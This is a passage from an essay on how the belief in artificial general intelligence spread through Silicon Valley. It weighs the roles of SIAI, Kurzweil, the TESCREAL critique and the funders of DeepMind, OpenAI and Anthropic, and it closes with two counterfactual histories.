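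In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with two critics of the whole AGI movement, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says that many people in the field laughed at Musk when he began calling AI demonic, and that a researcher could simply avoid such talk. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement, recalls that its members struggled to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence at all. So for years neither the hopeful nor the frightening view of AGI got far with the people who were inventing deep learning.

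In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards to train a network that recognized the contents of photographs far better than any rival program. They didn't need to believe in AGI to do it. Anyone who came to expect AGI because of that network, or what followed from it, could have done so without ever hearing of Kurzweil or SIAI.

But Legg and his co-founders had started DeepMind two years before the Toronto result. A company needs only a handful of founders, so it didn't matter much that most of Kurzweil's readers went on with their lives. And one company can prompt people to start others. Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with the argument that people who think superintelligence is coming will stop at nothing to build it first. They add that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. Google's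 purchase of DeepMind had some of this effect on Musk and Altman, who didn't want Google to be the only company to build AGI.

The later results also depended partly on belief. The Toronto network was cheap, but GPT-3 was very expensive, and somebody had to expect a lot from a larger language model before paying for one. By 2020 believers were producing much of the evidence that persuaded everyone else. We can only guess how long that would have taken without them, though Google and Baidu were both spending heavily on neural networks by 2014 for ordinary commercial reasons such as speech recognition.

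The belief that came from books was therefore strong enough for a few founders and too weak for the industry.

### Money and colleagues

DeepMind's funding is evidence that the founders needed the AI risk organizations. Hassabis reached Thiel through SIAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who invested later, was another SIAI donor.

Hassabis probably had no easier way to fund AGI research than Thiel's £1.4 million, since he spent a year preparing for one minute with Thiel. People with weaker credentials raise that much every week, but they raise it for products. Hassabis might have found another rich eccentric. He might also have raised the money by promising a video game and leaving out AGI, but then DeepMind could have become a video game company.

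Money from funders concerned about AI risk was much more important to the later laboratories. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, and $500 million of that, or 71 percent, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another funder of work on AI risk, supplied part of the rest.

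Yudkowsky's website LessWrong also gave people who cared about AGI a way to find colleagues, because they could read each other's arguments there and learn each other's names. There were few other ways to do this in the early 2010s. University departments mostly considered the subject disreputable, and the people who gathered at Singularity University were enthusiastic about the future but more interested in projects like 3D-printing houses. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, reports that OpenAI's founders and staff included LessWrong readers. As evidence of where they got their belief in AGI, this has the same weakness as the evidence about Kurzweil's readers, because people who already care about AGI are the ones who find a website full of arguments about it. But the site could have helped them find colleagues even if they already believed in AGI.

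Google is the best evidence that somebody who believed in AGI could find money and colleagues without SIAI. Page had wanted to build AI since 2000, and he had a search engine to pay for it. Google's winning bid for Hinton and his two students was $44 million, about twenty times Thiel's stake in DeepMind, and Google Brain was running before anyone there had to consult an AI risk organization. It's doubtful that a believer could have found the same support outside Google. Even Google, by itself, might have produced excellent search, translation and speech recognition for many years without anyone there calling the goal AGI, as Goertzel thought was happening in 2007.

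### Gebru and Torres: one movement, not two

All of this assumes that the optimists and the worriers were separate enough for one group to have existed without the other. Gebru and Torres deny this. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are the community around LessWrong, who try to train themselves to reason better. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously, because so many people could live in it. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant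 goal in AI.

Gebru and Torres have a lot of evidence that these movements overlap. Their favourite example is Nick Bostrom, who posted on the Extropian list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the main effective altruist organization for years. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that these people "all go to the same conferences" and that this was why she and Torres combined the movements into one acronym. The funding overlaps too. Thiel funded SIAI and DeepMind, and later joined Musk and Altman in the $1 billion of pledges that launched OpenAI.

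The paper's main claim about belief is that utopia and apocalypse are two halves of one story. Torres told the same audience that accelerationists and doomers share a vision of digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Yudkowsky's history supports this, since he changed sides but kept nearly all his other beliefs. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on race and AI safety that adopts the idea of the bundle, argues that the threat of apocalypse also drives people to develop AGI first rather than leave it alone. Altman reasoned this way in a May 2015 email to Musk.

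If Gebru and Torres are right, Silicon Valley's belief in AGI came from the optimists and the worriers together, so it makes little sense to ask whether the optimists would have been enough by themselves.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, gives the most useful reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI rest on shared assumptions that outsiders miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares this to American politics, where a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists, for example,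 worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Shared assumptions and friends make it harder to say who caused what, but they don't make the question meaningless. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, and historians still ask which party was responsible for a law. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the acronym as covering "distinct but overlapping communities". That is about right, and such communities can have different effects.

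A more serious difficulty is deciding who belongs in the bundle. Gebru includes DeepMind's founders, "especially Shane Legg". This has some basis, since Legg took his forecast from Kurzweil, but he also said he didn't know much about extropians. Larry Page heard about AI from his father, and Son reached his belief by counting transistors. If Page and Son are outside the bundle, two of the richest backers of AI got their belief from somewhere else. If they count as members because they expect AGI, their membership can't explain that expectation.

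Tracing the money causes similar problems. Brian Atkins funded SIAI in 2000, and Thiel's money came years later, but Globaia's guide, a digest of the paper, says Yudkowsky founded SIAI that year with more than $1.6 million from Thiel. The guide also lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI. That money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI, and in a small industry links of that kind connect almost everyone.

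Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Some members of the Extropian list ranked races by intelligence. This history matters a good deal for judging what the movement valued, but much less for explaining why a software engineer in 2001 expected computers to catch up with people by 2028.

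Gebru herself gives the best evidence that the bundle doesn't explain everything. She says that Hinton, Bengio and the other deep learning researchers had been around for decades and weren't originally part of it, and that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI brought the two groups together. So the ideology and the method started out in separate groups. Torres, in a later article, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Deep learning was working by then, so it's hard to say whether the ideology was spreading on its own or because progress in the technology had begun to make it look sensible.

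### Fisher and Severini: a quarrel about history

Fisher and Severini also put optimists and worriers in one camp, but for a different reason. Their "transformationalists" are people who expect AGI to change society profoundly, whether or not they share values, friends or funders. Kurzweil and Bostrom qualify, and so does Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, who avoids the word "Singularity" but treats exponential progress as close to unstoppable.

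On this account, they differ from sceptics in how they answer three questions that no experiment has settled. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell? How far into the past and future does it make sense to extend a trend? And do new ideas overcome obstacles faster than new obstacles appear? If they do, progress accelerates and something like Kurzweil's future follows. Progress stays steady if ideas only keep pace with the obstacles, and stalls if they fall behind.

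Sceptics have figures to support them on the last question. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, so a field has to double its research effort in that time to keep improving at the same pace. But sceptics can also trust their curves too much. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's old opponent, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

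This account makes the problem of self-selected readers worse for Kurzweil. His charts will persuade readers who already see history as one long acceleration, but will look like numerology to others. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) suggests where Silicon Valley's readers might have got that view of history. It treats transhumanism as one expression of an older faith in technology as the best answer to any problem. That faith had already appeared in the "Californian Ideology", a mixture of free-market politics and hopes of liberation by computer that two critics described in the 1990s. People who had absorbed it needed little persuading, and another writer would have found an eager audience among them if Kurzweil hadn't.

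Fisher and Severini also suspect that the optimists supplied some of the worriers' evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on expert surveys for his AGI dates. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, where believers in AGI were surely overrepresented. If those experts had absorbed singularitarian ideas, then the dates in the book that alarmed Musk and Altman came indirectly from the people Bostrom claimed to improve on. Nobody asked the respondents what they had read, so this remains a suspicion.

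The account is less good at explaining why people changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried in 2023, and Gates gave up his doubts about language models after one passed a biology exam. There is no sign that any of them had revised their theory of history. They had seen a machine do something they didn't expect. People who believed in AGI early probably did so because of their views about the course of technology, but most of those who came to believe later were persuaded by results like these.

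### Two histories that didn't happen

The table gives a rough judgment of what would have become of each claim about AGI by about 2015 in two hypothetical cases. In the first, nobody founds SIAI, so there is no Summit and no LessWrong, but Yudkowsky still argues on mailing lists and Bostrom still works at Oxford. In the second, SIAI exists, but Kurzweil sticks to music synthesizers and never writes about the future.

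| Claim | No SIAI and no Summit | No books by Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Survives in all the founders; almost certain | Survives in all the founders; almost certain |
| It is near | Survives in Legg, Son and Kurzweil's other readers; likely | Survives in Son and Yudkowsky; about even odds for Legg |
| It would transform the world | Survives in Legg, Page and Son; very likely | Survives in Page, Son, Yudkowsky and Bostrom; very likely |
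| It would be good | Survives in Page and Son, and Musk may never doubt it; likely | Survives in Page and Son, but fewer executives hear of it; likely |
| It is worth money or a career | Survives at Google and in Son; doubtful for DeepMind, unlikely for OpenAI as we know it | Survives at Google and in Son and Amodei; doubtful for DeepMind |

Without SIAI, the belief in AGI would have survived largely intact. Legg would still have had his two trends, Page his idea of a perfect search engine, and Altman his memory of the single-algorithm theory from Stanford. It is uncertain what they would have done about it. Legg would still have returned to university and probably met Hassabis in London, since neither step obviously depended on SIAI. But the two would then have had to raise £1.4 million from someone other than Peter Thiel, or from Thiel without an easy way to meet him.

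OpenAI is less likely than DeepMind to have existed in this history. Musk took up the subject because Hassabis frightened him over lunch, and without DeepMind they might never have had that conversation. Bostrom had written about dangerous superintelligence by 1998, so he might well have written his book anyway and alarmed Musk in 2014. But Musk would then have feared a technology that nobody he knew was building, and he might have given Bostrom money and returned to his work on rockets. Some company would probably still have set out to compete with Google once language models worked, but it would have had less reason to start as a nonprofit, and its founders would have talked less about extinction. Anthropic is very hard to imagine in this history, because its founders came from OpenAI.

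With the optimistic current alone, the industry might have come to believe in AGI two to five years later, though this is only a guess. Deep learning was improving quickly from 2012, and Amodei saw his smooth trends at Baidu, which had no connection to SIAI. The delay could have been much longer if large language models depended on a few people willing to pursue scale before it had produced results.

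Without Kurzweil, SIAI would have been surprisingly little changed. Yudkowsky got his idea of the Singularity from Vinge in 1996, and Bostrom's dates used Moravec's figures. Page and Son would have been little affected either. Amodei would not have had the book that introduced him to the idea, but he would still have had the results that convinced him. Singularity University would not have existed, and managers would have been a good deal less enthusiastic, which would mainly have made it harder for AI companies to raise money and sell products later.

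Nearly all the uncertainty concerns Legg. He might have found his two trends elsewhere in 2001, because Moravec and Bostrom had both published forecasts based on hardware, and his colleagues at Webmind talked about them constantly. The part of his argument about data and algorithms seems to have been his own. But he might have remained a software engineer, in which case he would not have written a thesis on superintelligence or been at University College London in 2009, when Hassabis was looking for someone who took AGI seriously. Hassabis, who had wanted to build AI since he was a boy, would have needed another co-founder and another reason to think that twenty years was long enough.

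Legg would also have lost his connection to SIAI. He had won the prize and, in Mallaby's account, brought Hassabis to the Summit, so without Kurzweil's book in 2001, DeepMind might not have got Thiel's money in 2010. The Summit might not have existed either, since its organizers built the first one around Kurzweil's bestseller. But Thiel had become interested in SIAI partly because of Yudkowsky's work, and Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel without a conference if he had known who Hassabis was.
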